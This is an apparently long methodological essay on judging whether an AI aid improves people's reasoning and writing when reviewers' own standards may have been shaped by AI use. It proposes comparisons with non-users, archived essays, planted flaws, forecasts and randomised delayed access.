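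A shared cause isn't always harmful. If all six reviewers have read the same statute, their verdicts on a legal claim will be correlated because they are all well informed. Likewise, a good aid would spread good standards, so we should expect everyone's standards to change if it works. That is a fair answer to a sceptic who treats convergence as proof of harm. But a bad aid that many people use would also produce convergence, so this answer gives the organiser no reason to trust the panel's approval.

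If good standards spread more readily than bad ones, the fact that a standard is widely shared would give a reviewer a reason to trust it. But the experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues supports the claim that good standards spread more readily only for cases where people can see which strategy scores best.

### Whether standards need independent support

The third premise is that nothing independent supports the reviewers' standards. How much this matters depends on where the burden of proof lies. Vavova discusses a rule that requires people to lose confidence in a belief unless they have independent reason to think they are reliable on such matters. Vavova defends a less strict rule, which requires this only if they have independent reason to think they are unreliable.

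White and Vavova both distrust the strict rule because it leads to scepticism about almost everything. The rule would disqualify a reviewer from 2019 too, since she couldn't have proved that her idea of a good essay was sound without relying on other things her teachers had taught her. White concludes that people must sometimes endorse their own reasoning without independent support. Vavova objects that this would let people dismiss real evidence of error.

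In Vavova's main example of such evidence, you watch a video, read some data on whether pets help elderly patients, and find the data convincing. The experimenters then tell you that half the videos contained hidden cues that pushed viewers towards that conclusion. You can't reply that the data are convincing, so you must have seen a video without the cues. You might have, but someone who had seen the cues would say the same thing. You could always have been wrong, but now you have evidence that the chance of error is about 50%.

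Exposed reviewers have this kind of evidence about some of their standards. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found shifts in opinion, which are a reason to discount an exposed panel's sympathy for one side of a moral dispute. Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted text is appealing, which is a reason to discount the panel's liking for fluent prose. Neither finding gives much reason to doubt that the panel can see when a conclusion doesn't follow.

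For other standards, the organiser may feel uneasy without having any evidence of error. Yarandi, in *On the practical significance of irrelevant factors*, calls these "gray cases", in which learning where a belief came from causes worry but does not justify giving the belief up. Yarandi argues that the worried person has a reason, though not a strict requirement, to do something that would ease the worry. For the organiser, that means looking for evidence that doesn't depend on the panel's standards.

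The sceptic may go further and doubt every standard that anyone now holds. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose other beliefs all depend on the one in doubt. If he sets that belief aside, he has nothing left to help him judge whether he is wrong. Doubting all AI-shaped judgment would raise the same problem, because people would need to trust some of their standards to assess the evidence that AI had changed those standards.

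So far the question has been what a reviewer may go on believing, but the organiser wants to know how much a further favourable opinion should change her mind. A reviewer may be entitled to keep her standards even if her approval gives other people little new evidence. Goldman holds that an outsider can count a second expert's agreement as extra support only if she has good reason to think it is at least partly independent. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that people could instead assume independence until they had evidence against it. Goldman rejected this because experts in the same field so often share an influence. The sceptic's third premise is therefore too demanding as a test of what reviewers may believe, but something like it is reasonable for an organiser who wants to count six approvals as six pieces of evidence.

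### Judges who know both kinds of work

Replacing exposed reviewers with unexposed ones may not help, because the unexposed reviewers may know less. Someone who has never used an AI aid to think through a question may not recognise what a good aid can add, such as an objection from people in a part of society she has never encountered.

The classic argument for preferring experienced judges is Mill's comparison of pleasures, in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*. Mill argues that if almost everyone who knows two pleasures prefers one, even though it brings more discontent, that one is better. If they disagree, the majority should decide. On his view, a fool who is happy with his life has no standing to say it is better than Socrates' life, since he knows only his own life.

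By Mill's test, most exposed reviewers in 2026 are well qualified. Anyone who finished school before chatbots arrived spent years with unaided writing and now knows AI-aided writing as well. The test counts against the rare person who has avoided AI completely, because they know only unaided writing. In another twenty years, it will also count against many reviewers who know only AI-aided writing.

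One objection is that getting to know something can change the judge. Mill recognized this when he tried to explain why some people who once enjoyed poetry and ideas later give them up for idleness. He compared the capacity for higher pleasures to a tender plant that dies without care. He thought these people's choice didn't count because they had lost the ability to enjoy one of the two alternatives. But a reviewer who has spent a year reading tidy, balanced summaries may similarly have lost her patience for a difficult argument. If Mill can disqualify judges whose experience has dulled them, a critic of AI aids can do the same, and each side will be tempted to disqualify the judges who disagree with it.

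The organiser could look for such changes by having half of a group of new judges work with the aid for a month and then without it for a month, while the other half does the reverse. All the judges would then know both ways of working. If those who used the aid more recently like aided essays much better, recent use has influenced their judgment as well as informing it. Finding no difference would prove little, since the aid could have changed both halves permanently.

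Asking judges to name specific flaws helps here, as it does in cross-judging, because a colleague who doesn't use AI can reread the essay and check whether the flaws are there. Agreement from a colleague who had first spent a month using a chatbot wouldn't help, because that colleague would be another exposed judge.

Mill's test also suits pleasures better than arguments. Experienced people's preferences are some of the best possible evidence about which pleasure is better. But whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on anyone's preference, and a reviewer with no experience of AI can check this by reading carefully. The test is most tempting for questions of taste and value, but those are also the questions where experience could change a judge without anyone being able to tell.

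### AI-shaped judgment as the new normal

Another response rejects the word "contamination". It holds that if most adults now think with the help of AI, then AI-shaped judgment is how people judge, and looking for reviewers untouched by AI is like looking for readers uninfluenced by printing. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a paper on AI use by participants in online studies, closes by asking when researchers should treat AI's involvement as part of the "ecological baseline" of human responding. The paper notes that to answer this, researchers must specify which "target cognitive system" they are studying. That could be a person thinking alone or a person with her usual tools.

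The view is right for some purposes. If a campaign group wants to know whether aided letters will persuade today's voters, it should test the letters on people with the same AI habits as those voters. A panel of people who have never used a chatbot would give a less useful answer.

The argument that shared exposure doesn't discredit reviewers is also fairly convincing for conventions. If most readers now find short sections with headings easier to follow, then an essay with headings really is clearer for them. Dietrich and Spiekermann exclude such cases from their theorems, which require a correct answer that doesn't depend on what people think. Exposed readers can't all be wrong about clarity the way a jury can be wrong about a murder when readers' habits help determine what counts as clear.

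Universal belief that a waiting period protects patients from pressure doesn't make it true. Whether agreement can make moral values correct is more contested. If a community's shared standards settled moral questions, an exposed community's approval would be enough to justify an aid. But the values of Vavova's brainwashed population would then be justified too, which few people would accept.

The baseline can also change. A panel in 2028, after two years with different AI systems, might reverse the 2026 panel's verdict, and both panels would be normal for their time. An organiser who takes this view should report her finding as a fact about one population at one date.

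The view is right that there may be no standard the aids haven't influenced. An organiser can still ask how likely her panel would have been to approve a bad aid.

### How much to discount a favourable verdict

Suppose there is some chance that a taste shared with the aid decides the panel's verdict. If it does, the panel approves the aided essays 95% of the time, whatever their merit. If it doesn't, the panel approves them 90% of the time when the aid is good and 20% of the time when it is bad. With an 80% chance that shared taste decides, the probability of a favourable verdict is

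$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.90 = 0.94$$

for a good aid, and

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.80$$

for a bad one. Approval is only 1.175 times as likely if the aid is good, so it raises the organiser's confidence from 50% to 54%. The table gives the results for other cases, all starting from 50%.

| Chance that shared taste decides | Approval if the aid is good | Approval if the aid is bad | Confidence in the aid after approval | Confidence in the aid after rejection |
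|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| 40% | 92% | 50% | 65% | 14% |
| 80% | 94% | 80% | 54% | 23% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |

The sceptic's conclusion is exactly true only in the last row, but it is nearly true in the row above. A second panel from the same population hardly helps. If shared taste determines the second panel's verdict whenever it determines the first's, a second approval raises the 54% figure to only 55%. An organiser who assumed both panels were independent and unbiased would be 95% confident.

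Like users' complaints, a panel's rejection remains informative for longer than its approval. But if the panel shares a dislike of AI style, its approval is more informative.

The more likely a panel is to favour a bad aid, the less weight the organiser should give its favourable verdict. She should estimate that likelihood before she sees the scores, with a specific bad aid in mind. For example, she can imagine an aid that makes essays longer, smoother and more balanced but leaves the main objection unanswered, and ask how often a panel like hers would prefer those essays.

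She can test her estimate with decoys. An editor makes 20 unaided essays more polished and balanced without improving their arguments. The panel, unaware of the editing, compares each edited essay with its original. If it prefers the edited version in 16 of the 20 pairs, it would probably have approved the bad aid too.

The organiser should estimate how often reviewers would approve a bad aid separately for each kind of question. Suppose they would approve a good aid 90% of the time on every kind. Reviewers who have to look up every factual claim might approve a bad aid's facts only 10% of the time, so their approval would raise her confidence that the aid is good from 50% to 90%. If they would approve a bad aid's reasoning half the time, her confidence rises only to 64%. If they would approve its values 85% of the time, it rises to 51%, and she learns almost nothing from the panel about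 whether the participants' values improved. When she can't decide between two estimates, she should report the result for each, so that readers can see how much depends on the choice.

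## Finding comparisons the aid has not shaped

A favourable verdict is stronger evidence that an aid is good if the reviewers would have been unlikely to approve a bad one. The organiser can make such a mistake less likely by adding comparisons with people, records or outcomes that the aid has had little chance to influence. None of these is completely independent of AI, but they can be misleading in different ways, so using several together can rule out explanations that any one would leave open.

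### Reviewers who rarely use AI

Non-users are easier to find than counts of weekly users might lead an organiser to expect. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, and 51% said they never used chatbots. An organiser who wanted 20 non-users from the general public would need to screen about 40 people, though probably many more if the reviewers also had to be lawyers or nurses.

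If non-users prefer the aided essays as much as regular users do, personal use of AI probably doesn't explain the preference. If they don't, the reason may be some other difference between the groups, such as age. In the survey, 77% of people aged 65 and over never used a chatbot, compared with 34% of those under 30. Suppose regular users favour aided essays by 0.6 points and non-users by 0.2. Age could explain the whole difference if younger people favour them by 0.7 and older people by 0.1, whether or not they use AI, and if five in six users are young and five in six non-users are old. Schooling matters too, since trained writers and general readers reached opposite verdicts in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues.

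Reviewers' opinions of AI are harder to match. Among the non-users, 76% said they avoided chatbots partly because they distrusted their accuracy, and such reviewers might mark down any essay they suspected of AI help. They are probably also the people least able to recognise AI prose, which would limit how many essays they marked down for this reason. Not all users approve of AI either. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of adults under 30 expect AI to harm society, a larger share than in any older group, though most adults under 30 use chatbots. The organiser should therefore pair each non-user with a regular user of similar age, schooling and opinion of AI, and compare scores within pairs.

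The non-users should also do their judging in a supervised room, because an online panel of supposed non-users could include many people who use AI to judge. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* reports that nearly a third of people doing text-heavy paid tasks online say they use language models.

Reviewers from another country or language can show which standards are local conventions. In *Fifty years of A-level mathematics*, Jones, Wheadon and colleagues asked mathematicians from various countries to compare English exam answers from different decades. These judges would not share expectations formed by taking the exam at school. Similarly, a reviewer from a country where essayists usually argue one side may see no merit in giving both sides equal space.

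But living abroad doesn't guarantee independence. People in many countries use the same chatbots, and *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper on how AI-generated wording becomes standard usage, cites evidence that AI-assisted writing drifts towards Western styles. Foreign reviewers may also disagree about assisted dying for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a different view of the family's role. Translating the essays is another problem, because human translators are expensive and AI translation would add AI's style to both groups' work.

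Recruiting people who use a different company's AI is cheap, but it adds little if the systems share the same biases. The three models that Röttger and colleagues tested distorted people's opinions in the same direction, and Kohli's nine AI judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites further studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than would happen by chance, and warns that counting providers may overstate diversity. Users of two similar systems could therefore both prefer worse essays, just as aided and unaided judges with the same taste can.

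### Delayed access and paid abstention

A lottery can decide who gets the aid now and who gets it later. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 155 university students to get an AI tutor for mathematical proofs after either their first midterm exam or their second. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) reports that early access raised homework scores by about 2.7 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 5.1). The difference disappeared once both groups had the tutor.

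Because people are randomly assigned to get the aid now or later, the two groups should differ little in age, schooling or outlook. The promise of later access may also persuade some people to take part who would otherwise refuse to work without AI. But the comparison ends once the second group gets the aid, and people waiting for one aid can use another.

In the running example, delayed access would let the organiser see whether using the aid changes people's standards. The unaided participants would judge ten essays before receiving the aid and ten more after using it for a month. If their preference for aided essays rises from 0.4 to 1.2 points while the first group's stays at 1.4, the aid has probably changed how they judge. This wouldn't show whether they now judge better, so both rounds should include essays with known flaws.

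Companies sometimes create a similar comparison by releasing a tool in some places first. The petition site Change.org gave writers in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI drafting tool eleven weeks before it gave the tool to writers in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compared how petitions changed in those countries with how they changed in Australia. Access to the tool made the typical petition 49% longer and made petitions more alike. Because the countries that got the tool first were not chosen by lottery, this comparison depends on the assumption that petitions in all four countries would otherwise have changed in parallel, as they had before the launch.

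Where almost everyone already uses AI, the organiser can pay some reviewers to stop. Zhao and colleagues expect experiments like theirs to become more necessary as non-users become rarer. They paid $40 a week, and at that rate it would cost $3,200 to have 20 reviewers stop for four weeks. The organiser would recruit 40 regular users who agree either to keep using AI or to stop, and choose at random which 20 stop.

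If the abstainers favour aided essays less than the others do, recent use was affecting reviewers' judgment. If the groups don't differ, recent use may not matter, or a month may be too short to undo years of habit. Abstention also can't remove what reviewers pick up from colleagues and what they read.

### Re-scoring old essays

The aid can't have influenced the standards in records made before it existed. These might include a 2019 marking guide for ethics essays, the marks examiners gave using it, or a list from that year of objections that experts thought any essay on assisted dying should answer. An organiser can reuse old criteria with little effort, though present reviewers may read new meanings into words such as "balanced". Old marks are more useful because they show how people applied the criteria.

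NCES, the agency that runs the US national school assessment (NAEP), routinely checks whether scorers' standards have shifted. It has current scorers rescore answers from an earlier assessment and compares the new scores with the original ones. It expects agreement across years to be about as high as agreement between two scorers in the earlier year. On a complex six-point writing question, it considers 60% exact agreement acceptable.

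An organiser could do the same with 36 essays that examiners marked in 2019. Someone retypes them to remove handwriting and old layouts, then mixes them at random with the new essays. Reviewers score them all with the 2019 criteria, without knowing that some are old. Jones and colleagues similarly reset old exam questions in a uniform typeface and rewrote the answers by hand. None of their 20 judges guessed that the study was about changing standards.

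The organiser then compares the marks for different kinds of old essay, as in this invented example:

| Archived essays | Average mark in 2019 | Average mark from present judges | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space for each side | 6.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 |
| Mostly one side | 6.2 | 5.7 | −0.5 |

Present judges are 0.3 points harsher on average, which would affect aided and unaided essays alike. But their preference for balanced essays has risen from 0.2 points to 0.6, which could favour the aid. An agreement rate alone might not reveal this shift, because it doesn't show the direction of a change.

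Archives can mislead because old standards may have been worse and the law may have changed since. Few essays from 2019 look much like AI writing, so re-scoring them may not show whether reviewers have come to prefer features that were rare then. The archive may also have helped to shape the aid. If developers trained the aid on published model answers, it could reproduce the form of those answers without their reasoning.

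Something like this seems to have happened on Change.org. With the AI tool, petitions became more like earlier successful ones in length and vocabulary, but no more successful. Corpus and colleagues had independent raters score a sample of petitions for writing quality and persuasiveness. High scores predicted success before the tool arrived, but afterwards they predicted it less well or even predicted failure. A standard that worked in 2019 can stop working once a tool lets people easily meet it without the effort or knowledge it used to indicate.

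### Studies of changing judgment

The closest large study of drift since ChatGPT's release concerns judgments of AI answers rather than of moral essays. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models and can vote that both are bad. The votes were cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change.

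For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, from a base of about 17%. The rise remained when Chen and colleagues compared each voter's later votes with their earlier ones, and when they controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the questions. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, so they seem to have started with higher standards. The researchers think people came to expect more as AI improved.

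Voters still agreed on which model was better, since the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change in 2024. The researchers used other pairs of models to estimate how harsh voters were in general each month. Subtracting that estimate reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An organiser who gives every panel the same archived essays can correct for harshness in the same way.

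The stable ranking is less reassuring about AI's influence because both answers in every pair came from AI. If voters had come to like features that all AI models share, the ranking would have stayed the same. The study can't show whether people's preference for AI writing over human writing changed.

Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used archived reviews to examine whether reviewers have become less independent. An AI model listed the problems that each reviewer of a paper raised, and Gusev measured what share of the problems in the shorter of two lists also appeared in the other. In reviews for the machine-learning conference ICLR, this overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. The average number of new problems that a third review added fell from 6.1 to 5.5.

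In 2026 and 2027, two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. The detector might simply flag people who make common criticisms, so Gusev repeated the comparison on reviews from before ChatGPT, treating those with the highest detector scores as flagged. The gap was −3.3 points in 2020 and close to zero in 2023, so high detector scores alone don't produce the later gap.

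But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of these reviewers may have used AI without leaving traces, or picked up its usual criticisms from other people. The cause may also have nothing to do with AI. Gusev's method measures which problems reviewers notice, which is closer to a standard of judgment than vocabulary is, but it doesn't show whether the shared criticisms are good.

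### Separating AI's effect from ordinary change

Standards also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, a summary of a study published in 2019, reports that essay scorers became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. This changed students' final scores by less than one point, on scales spanning hundreds of points. Standards can change more over longer periods. The judges recruited by Jones and colleagues thought a grade B answer from 1996 or 2012 was about as good as a grade E answer from the 1960s, but they were applying present-day values, and 1960s mathematicians might have disagreed.

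*Technohybridism* suggests comparing places, institutions or fields that adopted AI to different degrees. If standards changed just as much where people use little AI, or began to change before AI arrived, AI is probably not the cause. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) applies this approach to grades by comparing courses where students could easily have AI do their work with courses where they couldn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

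The organiser can make this comparison with her archived essays. Suppose regular AI users prefer balance 0.4 points more than the 2019 examiners did, and non-users 0.15 points more. If the two groups would otherwise have changed equally, using AI accounts for about 0.25 points of the users' increase. The remaining 0.15 could be ordinary change or AI's influence on people who don't use it. Comparing how much non-users changed in early-adopting and late-adopting fields might help separate these two causes, but non-users in late-adopting fields may still read AI-shaped text elsewhere.

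*Technohybridism* finds no systematic evidence on whether wording from AI has entered marking guides, or whether reviewers now correct other people's work to be more like it. It adds that finding no change wouldn't prove AI has no influence, since AI may help preserve existing habits.

### Outcomes that don't depend on opinion

Planting errors is among the easiest tests to run. Suppose an editor adds 40 flaws to practice essays, half in plain prose and half in the polished, balanced prose that the aid encourages. If reviewers catch 14 of the 20 flaws in plain prose but only 8 of the others, the aid's style is probably making them miss mistakes. The editor should include each kind of flaw in both styles, so that neither set is inherently harder to spot. The test covers only the flaws the editor thought to include.

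For some questions, a computer can check the whole argument. If participants used an aid to learn mathematics, a proof-checking program could test the proofs they later write alone. A proof's elegance wouldn't affect the result, but the result also wouldn't show whether the theorem was worth proving. Few arguments about assisted dying can be written in a form such a program could check.

Forecasts test beliefs about the world. Participants could estimate the chance that a certain parliament will pass an assisted dying law within a year, or that doctors will refuse more than a quarter of requests in a country that already has such a law. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.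 Participants should make these forecasts without the aid, or the score may measure the aid's accuracy instead of theirs.

Outcomes can also show whether people who moved towards AI's view were learning. Spiro tested for AI influence on human forecasts using 179 questions. After ChatGPT's release, the forecasts moved towards AI models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But they also moved towards what eventually happened, and once Spiro accounted for that, the remaining link to the AI models was small and not statistically significant. The test was weak, but without known outcomes nobody could have separated AI influence from learning.

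The main drawback of forecasts is the wait for questions to resolve. They also have to resolve after the aid's training ended, because an aid trained on the answers could pass them to its users. In Spiro's data, 27% of the questions showed signs that the AI models had learned the results in training. Each participant also needs to answer dozens of questions, or luck will decide the ranking.

The organiser could also give participants ten recent studies about patients' decisions, ask which findings would hold up, and compare their answers with later attempts to repeat the studies. A replication can fail even when the original finding is true, for example because its sample was small, so this measure is noisier than a forecast with a clear result.

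Other people's responses can show whether the aid benefits anyone besides its users. On Change.org, raters scored petitions written with access to the AI tool almost one standard deviation higher for writing quality, which on its own would have looked like a clear success. But the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points (confidence interval −6.4 to 1.3), so there was no sign of improvement.

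The raters may still have been right about the text. Corpus and colleagues suggest that people may feel less attached to a petition that AI drafted, and so share it less. Readers may also have suspected that AI was involved and turned away. The petitions' outcomes could therefore reflect these reactions rather than the quality of the reasoning.

The AI tutor's results show a similar gap, since better homework did not lead to better exam marks. But in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), proctors watched students learn with or without access to AI, and those with access scored higher on a test a week later.

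For the essays on assisted dying, patients could read a leaflet based on each essay and answer questions about their legal rights. This would test whether the essays give readers accurate information, but not whether patients ought to have those rights. Two participants could agree on how often relatives pressure patients and how well a waiting period reduces that pressure, and still disagree about how many such cases a law may allow for the sake of patients who want to die. Outcomes can sometimes change a moral view by correcting the factual beliefs behind it, but they can't settle a disagreement that remains once both sides accept the facts.

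### Estimating the verdict at zero exposure

If non-users are too rare or too unusual, the organiser might try to calculate what they would say. Suppose she groups her judges by how much they use AI:

| Hours of AI use a week | Preference for aided essays |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.24 |

Each extra hour goes with a rise of 0.02 points, so a straight line through the results is

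$$\text{preference} = 0.20 + 0.02h$$

where $h$ is hours a week. At zero hours, the preference is 0.20. The organiser might conclude that the aid improves essays by 0.20 points and that exposure explains the rest.

That conclusion fails if people who never use AI have absorbed the same standards from their surroundings. Let $D$ be the true difference in merit and $s$ the extra credit that everyone now gives to aided essays, whatever their own use. The line is then

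$$\text{preference} = (D + s) + 0.02h$$

and its value at zero is $D + s$, not $D$. An aid that improves essays by 0.20 in a society with no shared bias gives the same line as an aid that makes them 0.10 worse in a society where everyone overrates them by 0.30. More judges would make the 0.20 more precise without separating the two.

The archived essays allow a rough correction. In the earlier example, non-users valued balance 0.15 points more than the 2019 examiners did. If the aided and unaided essays differ mainly in balance, and by as much as the two kinds of archived essay do, the 2019 examiners might have favoured the aided essays by only $0.20 - 0.15 = 0.05$ points. This correction assumes that the 2019 standard was the better one.

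The line has other weaknesses. Judges chose how much AI to use, so light users may dislike AI writing for reasons that would remain if they used it more. The first hour or two of use might also change people more than later hours do, and the line would then miss a drop between two hours and zero. Hours may also be the wrong measure. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but the time they spent on it each day made no difference to the effect. That finding may not apply to judgment, but the organiser should record how long people have used AI as well as how heavily.

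Real differences between users may also be small. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* found that frequent AI users rated the logic of AI writing at 3.69 on average and occasional users at 3.49, while their ratings of its style differed by only 0.02. With the noise assumed earlier for cross-judging, 60 judges per group reading ten essays each would give every average a margin of error of about 0.3 points. The estimate at zero could then be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5, which is too wide a range to show whether the aid helps.

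### A design that combines several sources

For the running example, the organiser could proceed as follows:

1. Before anyone writes, she adopts marking criteria from 2019 and records which results would count for or against the aid.
2. A lottery gives 100 participants the aid now and the other 100 access after the first round of judging.
3. Everyone writes in a supervised room. Both groups then look for planted flaws and make forecasts without the aid, and each participant judges ten essays by other people.
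4. Three outside panels of 20, matched for age and schooling, judge the essays too. One consists of non-users. The organiser recruits 40 regular users for the others and pays a random half to stop using AI for four weeks before judging.
5. Each outside reviewer scores 30 essays: 20 by participants, six from the archive and four with planted flaws. Facts, reasoning and values get separate marks.
6. The late group receives the aid for a month, then judges new essays and looks for new flaws. The early group does the same, so that the organiser can see what would have changed anyway.

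Each outside panel would give every participant's essay two scores. At ten minutes an essay, the outside reading would take 300 hours, and the abstention payments would add $3,200. By the formula given earlier for cross-judging, two panels of 20 would still be too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about one point in their preference for aided essays. An organiser with more money should enlarge the panels before adding another kind of comparison.

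| Comparison | Would count for the aid | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-users and matched regular users | Both prefer the aided essays by similar amounts | Only regular users prefer them |
| Regular users who stop and who carry on | Both prefer the aided essays (weak support) | The preference shrinks among those who stop |
| Archived essays | Present judges value balance about as much as the 2019 examiners did, and still prefer aided essays | A new taste for balance is large enough to explain their preference |
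| Planted flaws | Aided participants catch more | They catch fewer, especially in polished prose |
| Forecasts | Aided participants are more accurate | They are less accurate, or more confident without being more accurate |
| Late group after a month with the aid | It catches more flaws than before, and the early group's results stay steady | It likes aided essays more but catches no more flaws |

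These results may conflict. If all three outside panels prefer the aided essays but aided participants catch fewer flaws, the organiser should judge reasoning by the number of flaws caught, because the panels may share a taste and the editor knows where the flaws are. If aided participants catch more flaws and forecast better but the non-users dislike their essays, the aid may have improved their thinking and made their writing less appealing to people who don't use AI. No such check exists for the scores on values, so if non-users and regular users disagree about whether the aided essays weigh a patient's wishes well, the organiser should report both verdicts.
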